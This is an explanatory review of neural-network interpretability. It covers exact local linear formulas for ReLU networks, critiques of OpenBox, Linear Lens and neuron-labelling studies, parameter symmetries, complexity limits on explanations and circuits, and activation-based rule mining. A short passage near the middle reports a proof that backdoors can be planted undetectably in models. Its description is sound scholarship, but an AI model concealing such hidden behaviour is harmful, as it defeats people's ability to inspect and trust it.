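The contribution formula remains exact for networks that use the sigmoid or tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. The local linear map is no longer exact for these networks, because the two functions have no straight pieces. Replacing the ones and zeros in each D with the function's slope at each neuron's pre-activation still gives the gradient, but these slopes change with the input.

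At z = 1, tanh has the value 0.76 and the slope 0.42. Extending that slope to z = 2 gives 1.18, which is above tanh's upper limit of 1, while the correct value is 0.96. Even at z = 1, the neuron's entry in D could be the slope, 0.42, or the activation divided by the pre-activation, 0.76. With suitable constants, both choices reproduce the output exactly at that point, but they assign different weights to the inputs. With ReLU the two choices are the same, because both are 1 when the pre-activation is positive and 0 when it is negative.

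### OpenBox

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) turned this derivation into an explanation method called OpenBox. The method works for any activation function made of straight pieces, and the paper left sigmoid and tanh to future work. OpenBox finds the activation pattern of each training example, calculates the formula for each pattern that occurs, and presents the weights in that formula as the explanation. It also uses the weights of the region's boundaries to explain why an example belongs to that region. Many boundaries are redundant because others already enclose the region.

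The tests used very small networks. One separated points in a plane, and the others distinguished ankle boots from bags and coats from pullovers in Fashion MNIST. Each network also had a second version, trained with constraints that kept its weights nonnegative and pushed many of them to zero.

| Task | Training examples | Hidden neurons | Possible patterns | Regions with training examples | The same, with constraints |
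|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | 20,000 | 22 | 4,194,304 | 266 | 41 |
| Boot or bag | 8,000 | 10 | 1,024 | 78 | 3 |
| Coat or pullover | 8,000 | 10 | 1,024 | 23 | 18 |

Chu and colleagues attribute the small number of regions to the strong correlations between neurons. Geometry also keeps the number low, at least for the points in a plane, because 22 straight lines can divide a plane into at most 254 pieces. The network exceeded this limit, with 266 regions, because the boundaries of neurons in later layers bend wherever they cross those of earlier ones.

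OpenBox was compared with LIME, which alters an input many times and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs. On 600 test images per task, the OpenBox formulas reproduced the network's probabilities exactly, as they must. LIME's models did not, and sometimes gave values below 0 or above 1. A more demanding test set the pixels with the largest weights to zero. In the constrained networks, this changed the predictions more when the weights came from OpenBox than when they came from LIME.

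Chu and colleagues also wanted similar images to get similar explanations. For about half of the images, the most similar other image had an identical formula. The other half include pairs on opposite sides of a boundary, where the formula changes abruptly even though the output doesn't. The two image networks had only ten hidden neurons each. Images probably share a formula much less often in a network with hundreds, because a single neuron is enough to give two images different formulas.

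The exact formula was not always easy to interpret. The weights for boots and bags, drawn as a picture, highlighted the ankle and heel of the boot, but those for coats and pullovers were cluttered. The constraints made the pictures clearer and barely changed the test accuracy (86.7% instead of 86.8%), but they apply during training, so they can't help with a network that is already trained.

In the constrained coat-and-pullover network, OpenBox found one region that contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, and the region's linear formula classified 89.4% of them correctly. Even if that formula got the other 126 images wrong, it would be right for 88% of the whole set, compared with 84.7% for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. Training the network had therefore produced a better linear formula than logistic regression did. Chu and colleagues liken the result to "divide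 and conquer", with the network setting aside a few difficult images so that a linear formula can separate the rest. They seem to have misread it, because setting images aside can explain very little of the difference in accuracy.

### Brain connections and autism

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Learning Approaches in Resting-State Functional Connectivity Analysis*, used the same derivation in a study of brain scans from 871 people at 17 sites, 403 with autism and 468 without. They divided each person's brain into 116 areas and measured how closely the activity in each pair of areas rose and fell together. They fed the resulting 6,670 numbers per person into a fully connected network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons and one output.

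The network used LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. The derivation still works if this constant replaces the zeros in D. After training, batch normalisation only multiplies and shifts each value, so it also fits into the formula. For each person, the result is one weight per connection and a constant.

The network classified 69.8% of people correctly in five-fold cross-validation, in which each person is classified by a network trained on other people. Always answering "no autism" would have been correct for 53.7%. The best competing network reached 69.0%, a difference smaller than the variation between the five rounds, and a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, reached 64.4%. The formulas are also exact for the about 30% of people the network misclassified.

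To describe the network as a whole, Hu and colleagues listed the 20 connections with the highest weights for each person and kept those that appeared on more than 95% of the lists. Fifteen connections met this threshold, but with LIME none did, even when the lists had 300 entries and the threshold was 20%. The 15 shared connections suggest that the formula's largest weights hardly changed from person to person, so the network may have applied nearly the same linear formula to most people.

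Only two of the 15 connections differed significantly between people with and without autism (p < 0.05). One links two areas of the right frontal lobe, and the other links the right hippocampus to the right middle temporal area. If none of the 15 really differed and the tests were independent, two or more would still be significant about one time in six. The researchers conclude that the network can find underlying features that do not differ between the groups. That is possible, since a linear formula can use one input to cancel noise in another, but the results would look the same if the network had put large weights on irrelevant connections.

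The ranking also uses only the weights from the formula, but a connection's effect on the difference between two people's scores also depends on how much its values differ between them. The group averages differ by 0.059 for the hippocampus connection and by 0.004 for a connection between two visual areas, so with equal weights, the hippocampus connection would contribute about 15 times as much to the difference between the groups' average scores. All 15 connections were on average slightly stronger in people with autism. This fits a ranking by signed weight, which would put the connections that count most strongly against autism at the bottom of the list.

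### Linear Lens

In *Linear Lens*, Danish, Aziz and colleagues (2026) explain a network using the terms of its pre-activations, without calculating the local linear map. They do this because they consider a layer fully explainable before the nonlinear function but "both theoretically and practically irreversible and unexplainable" after it. They object to methods that alter inputs or activations because these describe the network in a different state from the one that produced its decision.

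The sigmoid and tanh are reversible, so the claim of irreversibility is partly right. It holds for ReLU outputs of 0, which do not reveal the pre-activation behind them, but recording the pre-activations makes reversing ReLU unnecessary. The recorded values determine which neurons were on, and therefore the masks. Given the masks, the layer's output is an exact linear formula of its input. This local linear map requires no change to the network, so it also meets the researchers' own condition.

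For each neuron, Linear Lens multiplies each input by its weight, takes the absolute value and averages the result over many examples. It divides these averages by their total to get shares that add up to 1, then calculates the entropy of the shares, which is low if one input dominates and high if all inputs have similar shares. It labels a neuron monosemantic (responding to one input) if its entropy is more than 1.645 standard deviations below the layer's average, "dead" if it is more than 1.645 above, and polysemantic otherwise. For deeper layers, it uses the previous layer's activations instead of the inputs.

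The products are exact contributions, but the shares Linear Lens computes from them omit their signs and the neurons' on/off states. For input B in the small network, x₁ contributes 2 to the pre-activation of h₁ and x₂ contributes −3. Linear Lens would give them shares of 40% and 60%, which don't show that they oppose each other or that h₁ is off and has no effect on the output. The nonlinear function acts on the sum of the contributions, not on each one separately. This undercuts the researchers' argument that the order of the contributions survives the function because such functions never reverse the order of two values. The name "dead" is also confusing, as the researchers partly concede, because it could apply to a neuron that averages all its inputs and strongly affects the output.

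Danish and colleagues applied the method to networks that forecast the energy use of ten buildings or households and found that 86% to 98% of the neurons in the layers closest to the input were polysemantic. The rule almost guarantees such a result, because if the entropies in a layer follow a bell curve, 90% of the neurons will be within 1.645 standard deviations of the average, whatever the network has learned.

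The paper also includes a known-answer test, which uses a network whose workings are known in advance. This network has two neurons designed to respond to one input each, one to respond to two and one to respond weakly to all eight. The entropies came out in the intended order, from 0.26 to 2.06, so the measure worked, but the classification failed. The four entropies were −0.88, −0.78, 0.05 and 1.62 standard deviations from their average, which makes all four neurons polysemantic under the published rule. The paper instead lists them as monosemantic, monosemantic, polysemantic and dead. No network could have passed this test, because two neurons would have to be below −1.645 to count as monosemantic, and the squares of four such values always add up to 4.

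In a survey, 400 people also rated the explanations, and the researchers report that the later, more structured ones were easier to understand. The published figures are unreliable. For one rating, the table gives a median of 2.09, a maximum of 4.21 and a mean of 4.12, but with that median and maximum, the mean could be at most about 3.15. People can also find an explanation clear when it is incorrect.

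### What the local formula leaves out

At the input (3, 5), both hidden neurons of the small network are on, and the formula is y = x₂ − 4. Both neurons use x₁, but it does not appear in the formula because it adds 6 to the output through h₁ and subtracts 6 through h₂. A network that ignored x₁ could have the same formula in this region. The local linear map adds up all the routes from an input to the output, so explaining what happened inside the network also requires each neuron's contribution.

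The formula is also written in terms of the raw inputs. For a picture of a coat, it consists of 784 pixel weights, and a person has to look at them and decide whether they show a collar. The formula is much shorter than the parameter file, but it gives the arithmetic for only one region. A different coat, or the same coat without its collar, may fall in another region, where a different formula applies.

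## What proofs show the records cannot settle

The arithmetic in the two records is exact, but there are proven limits on what anyone can conclude from it. Two networks with different weights and activations can compute the same function. Some questions about a network can take impractically long to answer, even with every number available. Someone who builds a network can also hide behaviour in it. Each result depends on its own assumptions, and some of the results matter little for a small network trained in the ordinary way.

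### Reordering and rescaling neurons

The order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. If two neurons swap places and keep their weights and biases, the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. The clothing classifier has hidden layers of 400 and 100 neurons, so its neurons can be arranged in 400! × 100! ways (a number with 1,027 digits), all of which produce the same scores. Neuron 7 in one network therefore need not correspond to neuron 7 in another, even if both networks learned the same function.

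ReLU neurons can also change scale. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c multiplies its activation by c. Dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the effect on the network's output. In the network with two hidden neurons, c = 10 has the following effect on h₁ for input A.

| Quantity | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights of h₁ | 2 and −1 | 20 and −10 |
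| Activation of h₁ | 5 | 50 |
| Outgoing weight of h₁ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Contribution of h₁ to y | 5 | 5 |
| Local formula for y | 2x₁ − x₂ − 2 | 2x₁ − x₂ − 2 |

A heatmap of activations would show h₁ as ten times as bright in the rescaled network, although its effect on the output is the same. So comparing neurons by their brightness or the size of their weights is not fair, and importance scores based on weight size have the same weakness. Rescaling also changes biases, so it can move a neuron from one of Paul and colleagues' four bias groups to another without changing when the neuron fires.

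Local linear maps and contributions to the output do not depend on the scale, so one can compare them between neurons and between networks. Contributions to a hidden neuron grow with that neuron's factor. In the example, x₁'s contribution to h₁ rises from 6 to 60 and x₂'s from −1 to −10, so only their ratio is comparable. One can also compare one neuron's activations for different inputs, since their ratio stays the same. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) describes a network in a form that rescaling does not affect, using the product of the weights along each path from an input to the output. For the path from x₁ through h₁, this product is 2 × 1 before rescaling and 20 × 0.1 afterwards.

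A quantity that passes this test can still be a poor explanation. The unmasked product of weight matrices that Mohsen and colleagues used passes it too.

A neuron's scale after training can partly reflect the random values it started with. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) point out in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* that symmetries can keep certain quantities constant during an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. For rescaling, if training does not penalise large weights, the constant quantity is the sum of a neuron's squared incoming weights and squared bias, minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights.

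Rescaling does not preserve the function of a tanh network, but reversing the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights does, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). According to *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020), Chen and colleagues proved in 1993 that reordering neurons and reversing signs are the only smooth transformations that preserve the function of every tanh network. The size of a tanh activation is therefore more meaningful than its sign.

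### Are there other symmetries?

Phuong and Lampert studied whether a ReLU network's function determines its parameters, apart from the order of the neurons and the scale of their weights. They used folds, which are the boundaries between linear regions where the output bends. In the small network, the folds of h₁ and h₂ lie along the lines x₂ = 2x₁ and x₂ = x₁ + 1. A fold's position determines the neuron's incoming weights and bias up to a common factor. The sharpness of the bend determines the product of that factor and the outgoing weight.

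With several hidden layers, one also has to work out which layer each fold came from. A bent fold cannot come from the first layer, but if the folds do not cross, a straight one could come from any layer. Phuong and Lampert constructed a network whose folds cross often enough to determine the layer of each one.

Their theorem applies to architectures with at least two neurons in every hidden layer, no layer wider than the one before it, and a single output. For every such architecture, there is at least one network whose function determines its parameters up to reordering and positive rescaling. The comparison covers only "general" networks of the same architecture, which exclude special cases such as weights of exactly zero or neurons that cancel each other. Almost all networks with randomly chosen weights are general. But the theorem does not guarantee that the function of any particular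 trained network determines its parameters in this way.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) extended the result to every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons per hidden layer. It also removed the restriction to general networks and showed that the property holds for a range of nearby parameter settings. The number of independent ways to change the function is therefore the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron has one scale factor with no effect on the output. For the clothing classifier, that is 355,110 − 500 = 354,610.

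The same paper shows that other networks have further symmetries even though none of their neurons is superfluous. One source of such symmetries is a neuron that never switches off. From the second hidden layer on, neurons receive only activations, which are never negative, so a neuron with positive weights and a positive bias is always on. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that these neurons can make up for a reversal in others. Suppose that a single activation x, which is zero or more, feeds two neurons in either of these ways:

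- p = ReLU(x − 1), q = ReLU(x), output p + q
- p = ReLU(1 − x), q = ReLU(x), output p + 2q − 1

For x = 3, both networks output 5. In the first, p is on and contributes 2, and q contributes 3. In the second, p is off, q contributes 6, and the bias subtracts 1. So p matters in the first network but not in the second, even though the two behave identically.

Simpler changes have a similar effect. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, which would split h₁'s contribution of 5 into two contributions of 2.5. One can also add a neuron with any incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. It could be the brightest in a heatmap without affecting the output. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) shows that equivalent networks can even have different numbers of layers.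 For example, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) needs two hidden layers and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) needs one, but both leave values between 0 and 1 unchanged, turn lower values into 0, and turn higher values into 1.

The local linear map stays the same through all these changes because it depends only on the function. Contributions are equally exact, but they describe how one network computes the function, and another network could compute it differently.

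It is unclear how common the additional symmetries are in trained networks. For networks with one hidden layer, Gegenfurtner and colleagues report that reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries except in special cases. For deeper networks, *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) estimates the number of independent ways to change an untrained network's function. The experiments suggest that the probability of having no further symmetries falls towards 0 as networks get deeper and rises towards 1 as they get wider and have more inputs. A wide network with two hidden layers, such as the clothing classifier, is therefore relatively likely to have no further symmetries before training, although training could change this.

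### The cost of explaining a decision by its inputs

The local linear map is quick to calculate, but some questions concern inputs far outside the region where it holds. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied four such questions for models with binary inputs and yes-or-no outputs. They compared ReLU networks with linear models and decision diagrams, which include decision trees.

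The exclusive-or network from the first section illustrates the questions. For the input (1, 0), its answer is yes.

- *Minimum change* asks whether changing at most k inputs can reverse the answer. Here one change is enough.
- *Checking a sufficient reason* asks whether certain input values guarantee the answer, whatever the others are. Knowing only that x₁ = 1 does not, because x₂ = 1 would make the answer no.
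- *Minimum sufficient reason* asks whether any set of at most k input values guarantees the answer. In the example, k has to be 2.
- *Counting completions* asks how many ways of filling in the missing inputs lead to a yes. With x₁ = 1, one of the two ways does.

Computer scientists classify such problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with their size. Problems in P can be solved in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of their size. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly, and most researchers believe no such method exists. For a coNP-complete problem, a proposed counterexample is quick to check. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, since even checking a proposed solution can be a coNP-complete problem. In #P-complete problems, the task is to count the solutions.

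| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

In a linear model, each input supports or opposes the current answer by a fixed amount, so sorting the inputs by their support and switching the strongest ones first finds the minimum change. This shortcut fails in a ReLU network because switching one input can turn neurons on or off, which changes the weights of all the other inputs. If the clothing classifier received black-and-white images, there would be about 2.4 trillion ways to change exactly five of the 784 pixels.

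Barceló and colleagues take the table as support for the common belief that networks are harder to interpret than linear models or trees. They do not claim that complexity is the right definition of interpretability, and the table gives a reason for caution. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a single decision tree, which people often consider easy to interpret. A person can follow a tree's path from top to bottom without needing the shortest possible explanation.

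The paper also found that minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6, given a further unproven assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding a small sufficient reason is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, even for networks with one hidden layer.

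These questions cover all possible inputs, including black-and-white images, most of which are meaningless noise. *Hard to Explain* (2024) considers explanations that count only inputs a second model classifies as realistic. If that second model is a neural network, answering these questions about even a simple model is generally as hard as answering them about a neural network.

Accepting a less strict answer does not necessarily help either. A probabilistic sufficient reason only has to guarantee the answer for, say, 95% of the ways to fill in the other inputs. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reviews proofs that finding such reasons is hard for NP^PP, a class that combines searching with counting, including for neural networks. For combinations of decision trees, however, *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) reports that an algorithm can find a sufficient reason from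 which no input can be dropped in polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed, though the polynomial's degree may grow with that number.

### The cost of finding circuits

Adolfi and colleagues asked similar questions about neurons. They define a circuit as a subset of a network's neurons together with the connections between them. Because h₂ is off for input A, h₁ is enough to produce the output of 3. The inputs, h₁ and the output neuron therefore form a sufficient circuit for that input.

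| Question | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| *Sufficient circuit:* can at most k neurons reproduce the output on their own? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| *Ablation:* can setting at most k neurons to zero change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| *Clamping:* can fixing at most k neurons at a chosen value change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| *Patching:* can copying at most k activations from another input produce that input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
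| *Necessary circuit:* do at most k neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| *Robustness:* does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a chosen group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| *Counting:* how many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| *Quasi-minimal circuit:* which neurons are sufficient, with at least one known to be indispensable to them? | P | not known |
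| *Gnostic neurons:* which neurons exceed a threshold for one set of inputs and stay below it for another? | P | not known |

Most of the hard questions stay hard even if the network has few layers or a circuit close to the smallest is good enough. Robustness is an exception, because it becomes manageable when the chosen group is small.

A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find by switching off neurons one after another until the output changes, then restoring the last one. The remaining neurons are sufficient to produce the output, and this circuit needs the restored one, but it may not need all the others. For example, if three neurons contribute 3, 5 and −5 to an output, removing any one of them changes it, so a search that removes one neuron at a time keeps all three, although the first is enough by itself. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC, an automatic method that removes one component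 at a time, gives useful results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

The search for gnostic neurons is also fast, but its result depends on scale if all neurons share one threshold. With a threshold of 10, h₁ is below the threshold for input A in the original network, where its activation is 5, and above it in the rescaled one, where its activation is 50. Clamping also depends on scale, since fixing h₁ at 1 adds 1 to the output in the original network and 0.1 in the rescaled one. Setting h₁ to zero has the same effect in both.

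### What hardness means for a small trained network

If P and NP differ, as most researchers believe, no method can answer the NP-hard questions correctly and in polynomial time for every network. The questions can still be easy for some networks, such as the one with two hidden neurons, which has only four combinations to try. The proofs build networks that encode known hard problems, and training may never produce anything like them.

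The clothing classifier has 500 hidden neurons, which form 124,750 pairs. Testing whether ablating any pair changes the classification of one image takes about 44 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds or minutes. But there are 255 billion groups of five and about 2.5 × 10²⁰ groups of ten. Trying every combination therefore works for small groups, but larger ones require a method that uses the network's structure.

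Such methods may exist. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the NP-complete questions can be translated into satisfiability problems, which ask whether a logical formula can be true and for which good software exists. Hadad and colleagues (2026), as described in *Certified Circuits* (2026), use verification software to prove that a given circuit remains faithful to the network when the input changes slightly. That is a narrower task than finding the smallest circuit for all inputs.

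Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks are easy cases, because methods for finding circuits often disagree and return circuits that fail on other inputs. These failures are consistent with the proofs, but flawed methods could also cause them. Methods could also disagree because a network contains more than one valid circuit, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found in small trained networks.

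### Hidden behaviour

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser and colleagues, proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a person can hide behaviour in some networks from anyone who inspects the weights. The proof concerns deliberate concealment, so it is no reason to suspect an honestly trained network. But it does mean that even an expert with the complete parameter file cannot rule out hidden behaviour in a network from an untrusted source.

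## What studies of recorded activations have found

Researchers have studied particular trained networks by recording their activations for many inputs and looking for patterns, without altering the network. Such observational studies can find regularities, such as a neuron that fires mostly for sports news, and differences between the inputs a network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. These findings suggest hypotheses about how the network works, but they don't show that it uses the patterns found. For example, a neuron with outgoing weights of zero, like the one in the previous section, could fire for every sentence about Baghdad without affecting any decision.

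### Contribution analysis

In 1989, Sanger studied a small version of NETtalk, a network that converts written English into speech sounds. For every input, he calculated how much each hidden neuron contributed to each output neuron, which gave a three-dimensional array. He multiplied each contribution by the sign of the correct output, so a positive number meant that the neuron pushed the output towards the right answer. He then applied principal component analysis to two-dimensional slices of the array, each for a single output neuron or a single hidden neuron.

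Principal component analysis takes many quantities that rise and fall together and replaces them with a few new ones, called components. Each component is a weighted sum of the original quantities. The first component accounts for as much of the variation as a single weighted sum can, and each later one accounts for as much as possible of what remains. If two components cover most of the variation in 100 neurons' contributions, the researcher can look at the inputs that score highest and lowest on each and try to work out what they have in common.

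In 1993, Shultz and Elman's *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks* extended the method to networks whose connections skip layers. The cascade-correlation algorithm builds these networks by adding hidden neurons one at a time during training. Because the inputs also connect directly to the output, recording only the hidden neurons misses part of what reaches it, and the weights don't show how active each neuron is. Shultz and Elman therefore listed the contribution of every input and hidden neuron to the output for every training example, and analysed the whole table at once.

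In one experiment, three networks were trained to judge whether the sum of two digits was greater than, less than or equal to a third number. Two components were enough for each network. One separated "greater" from "less" and placed "equal" in the middle, and the other separated "equal" from the two unequal answers. The hidden neuron mainly served to detect equality. Addition did not require it, because every neuron already adds up its inputs.

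The method was less successful on a harder task, classifying points by which of two interlocking spirals they belonged to. The network could separate the spirals, but the components, though highly symmetrical, did not. Shultz and Elman suspected that multiplying by the sign of the correct answer had obscured the difference. Every point (x, y) on one spiral has a counterpart (−x, −y) on the other, and the later analysis found that the two have opposite scores on every component. Multiplying by opposite signs makes such pairs identical, so no component can separate them.

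In *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks* (1994), Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane left out this multiplication and also stopped standardising the contributions. Standardising divides each contribution by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies. Each weight is the same for every input, so the division cancels its size, and a neuron with a weight of 0.01 counts as much as one with a weight of 10. Without standardisation, two of the six components together separated the spirals, except for 11 of the 97 points on each. The network's method was the same in both analyses, so a pattern missing from a component plot may still be present in the network.

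Shultz and colleagues suggest using the components to predict the effect of removing a particular hidden neuron. An experiment could then test the prediction.

### A network that reads aloud

In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria compared several methods on one fully connected network, which had 300 sigmoid hidden neurons and converted letters into speech sounds. After training on 2,998 one-syllable words, the network pronounced all of them correctly, along with 98.8% of 166 made-up words. Each letter of each word was a separate input, so the training data yielded 12,744 lists of 300 activations.

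Cluster analysis, which groups inputs with similar activations, mostly separated vowels, consonants and silent letters. But among words with the letter i, it put "give" with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint", although the network pronounced all four correctly. Anyone relying on the clusters would have wrongly concluded that the network had learned the rules of English spelling but not the exceptions. Bullinaria points out that the network does not calculate distances between activation lists, so the clusters need not match its answers.

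Two- and three-dimensional plots from principal component analysis also left out most of what distinguished the words, because the first three components accounted for only 24% of the variation in the activations. Both methods treat all hidden neurons alike, including those with little influence on the output.

In discriminant analysis, the researcher divides the inputs into groups, and the method finds the weighted sum of activations that best separates them. Bullinaria used it to separate the long i of "pint" from the short i of "hit". With 160 examples, the separation was perfect, but it was also perfect when he assigned the examples to two groups at random, because 160 points in a space of 300 dimensions can be separated into almost any two groups. With all 511 training examples, the method scored 0.98 out of 1 for the real groups and 0.61 for random ones, but the weighted sum still failed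 on new words that the network classified correctly.

In the simplest and most reliable method, Bullinaria multiplied the hidden activations by the network's output weights, added them up and subtracted the threshold (a bias with its sign reversed). The results are the pre-activations of the output neurons, so they necessarily agree with the network's answers. A plot of the long-i neuron against the short-i neuron separated the two sounds. The words closest to the border included "pint", "hive" and "wind", whose spellings have competing pronunciations. The direction that discriminant analysis had found was at an angle of 113° to the one the network used. For a network with only 30 hidden neurons, the angle was 24°, so spare neurons had made discriminant analysis much less reliable.

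Only the last hidden layer has output weights, and this network had just one hidden layer. In deeper networks, earlier layers affect the output only through later ones, so the method does not apply directly to the earlier layers.

Bullinaria also describes work with Chater on how often a single contribution is larger than the total of all contributions, so that removing it would reverse the output. In one simple task, every input produced at least one such contribution when the network had the minimum number of hidden neurons, but none did when it had more than 150. In a large network, a decision may not be attributable to any single neuron.

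### Attaching concepts to neurons

More recently, researchers have tried to name each hidden neuron. In *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025) trained a network to sort news articles into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The network began with an LSTM, which processes text one word at a time. They studied the layer after it, a fully connected layer of 64 ReLU neurons. They trained the network on 120,000 articles, and it classified 90% of the 7,600 test articles correctly.

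They recorded all 64 activations for every test article. For each neuron, they collected the articles that produced at least 80% of its highest activation and those that produced at most 20%. They picked out words characteristic of the first set and removed those that were also common in the second. They then used WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, to find a concept for each remaining word. Because the thresholds depend on each neuron's own maximum, rescaling a neuron does not change its label.

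To test the labels, the researchers had GPT-4 write 20 sentences that contained a neuron's concepts and 20 that did not. They kept a label if at least eight of the first ten sentences with the concepts raised the neuron's activation above 80% of its maximum, and then repeated the test with the other ten.

| Step | Neurons remaining |
|---|---|
| All neurons in the layer | 64 |
| Active for some article, with a usable label | 53 |
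| Label confirmed with the first ten sentences | 31 |
| Label confirmed with the second ten | 25 |
| Significant difference between sentences with and without the concepts (p < 0.05) | 23 |

The last step used the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares every sentence in one group with every sentence in the other and counts how often the first group's sentence produces the higher activation. Both neurons that failed were labeled "company, institution". Testing on new sentences is better than reusing the articles that produced the labels. However, the researchers used the second ten sentences both to select the 25 neurons and to calculate their significance, which makes the results look somewhat stronger than they are.

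The published numbers are also inconsistent. Neuron 1 passed its threshold for 80% of the sentences with its concepts and 10% of those without, so at least one sentence without the concepts must have activated it more than two sentences with them did. But its z-score, −3.7796, is the most extreme possible for two groups of ten, and requires every sentence with the concepts to activate the neuron more than every sentence without them. The same kind of contradiction affects 16 of the 25 neurons, unless the percentages and z-scores come from different sentences. The text also gives 31 confirmed neurons after the first test, while the full table lists 32.

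Even if all the numbers were right, the labels might be too specific. Seven of the 25 neurons have labels about Iraq and Gaza, seven about sports, six about software, three about companies and two about space. These labels closely follow the four topics that the network was trained to recognise. A neuron that responds to world news in general would pass a test with sentences about Baghdad if the comparison sentences weren't about world news. A better comparison would use world news that doesn't mention the Middle East. The paper only requires that the comparison sentences not contain the neuron's concepts.

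WordNet also introduced errors. Two neurons received the label "oil, lipid, monetary_value", probably because WordNet classifies oil as a fat, while the articles were about oil prices. Neither neuron passed the second test.

Das and colleagues conclude that concepts activate neurons, "which in turn influence the network's output". Their experiment supports the claim that concepts activate neurons, but showing that those neurons influence the output requires the weights, which the researchers had but did not use. If the next layer is the output layer, each neuron's contributions would show how it affects the score for each topic.

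The method comes from research on images. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) tested 20 labelled neurons and found a significant difference for all but one. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) compared three ways of producing the labels. Concept induction, which searches a large hierarchy of concepts for one that fits the images, did about as well as a method based on an image-and-text model, and labels from GPT-4 did worst. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) applied the procedure to a 64-neuron layer in another image network.

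A neuron that usually fires when a concept is present may also fire when it is absent. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) measured how often this happens. The neuron labelled "building" had a positive activation for 43% of Google images without a building and 11% of such images in ADE20K, a research dataset. For "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a motorway, the figures were 85% and 45%. Raising the activation threshold from zero to 20% reduced the figures for "building" to 12% and 5%.

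Such false alarms matter more when the concept is rare. In the news study, the neuron labelled "software, code, internet" passed its threshold for 90% of the sentences with those concepts and 20% of those without. If 50 out of 1,000 articles were about software, the neuron would pass its threshold for about 45 of them and 190 of the others. Only about one in five of the articles above the threshold would be about software.

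### Rules learned from activations

An activation pattern for a whole network often fits very few inputs. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) therefore looked for patterns that cover only some of the neurons in one layer but still determine the answer. In the network with two hidden neurons, the output is −2 whenever both hidden neurons are off. If the rule can also use the sizes of activations, h₂ > 1 guarantees a positive output, because h₁ can only increase the output. Neither rule uses the inputs x₁ and x₂.

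*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that searches for such rules automatically. The tool records a layer's activations for many inputs, either as numbers or as on/off values, along with the network's answer or whether that answer was correct. It then trains a decision tree, which divides the inputs step by step with conditions such as "neuron 7 is off". Each branch that ends in a single outcome becomes a rule. A rule's support is the number of training inputs that satisfy it.

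The researchers tried this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its last two layers are fully connected, with 32 and 10 neurons. In the table below, precision is how often a rule is right about the images that satisfy it, and recall is the share of relevant images that satisfy it. The researchers measured both on images that Prophecy had not used to find the rules.

| Rule predicts | Layer | Recorded as | Support | Precision | Recall |
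|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified as 2 | 32 neurons | on/off | 917 | 94.7% | 18.4% |
| Correctly classified as 5 | 10 neurons | numbers | 4,332 | 100% | 78.2% |
| Misclassified | 32 neurons | numbers | 54 | 80% | 30% |

All three rules had a precision of 100% on the training images because Prophecy discards branches with mixed outcomes, so new images are a better test. On those, the precision of the rule for 2 stayed high, but the rule covered fewer than one in five of the relevant images. The rule for misclassified images was right four times out of five and missed most of the errors.

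The rule for 5 is less informative than one would expect from its numbers. It uses a layer with one neuron per digit, whose values are the network's output scores. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and the scores for eight of the other nine digits to stay below lower limits, so it nearly restates that the network chooses the digit with the highest score. The rule for 2 is more interesting because it uses an earlier layer.

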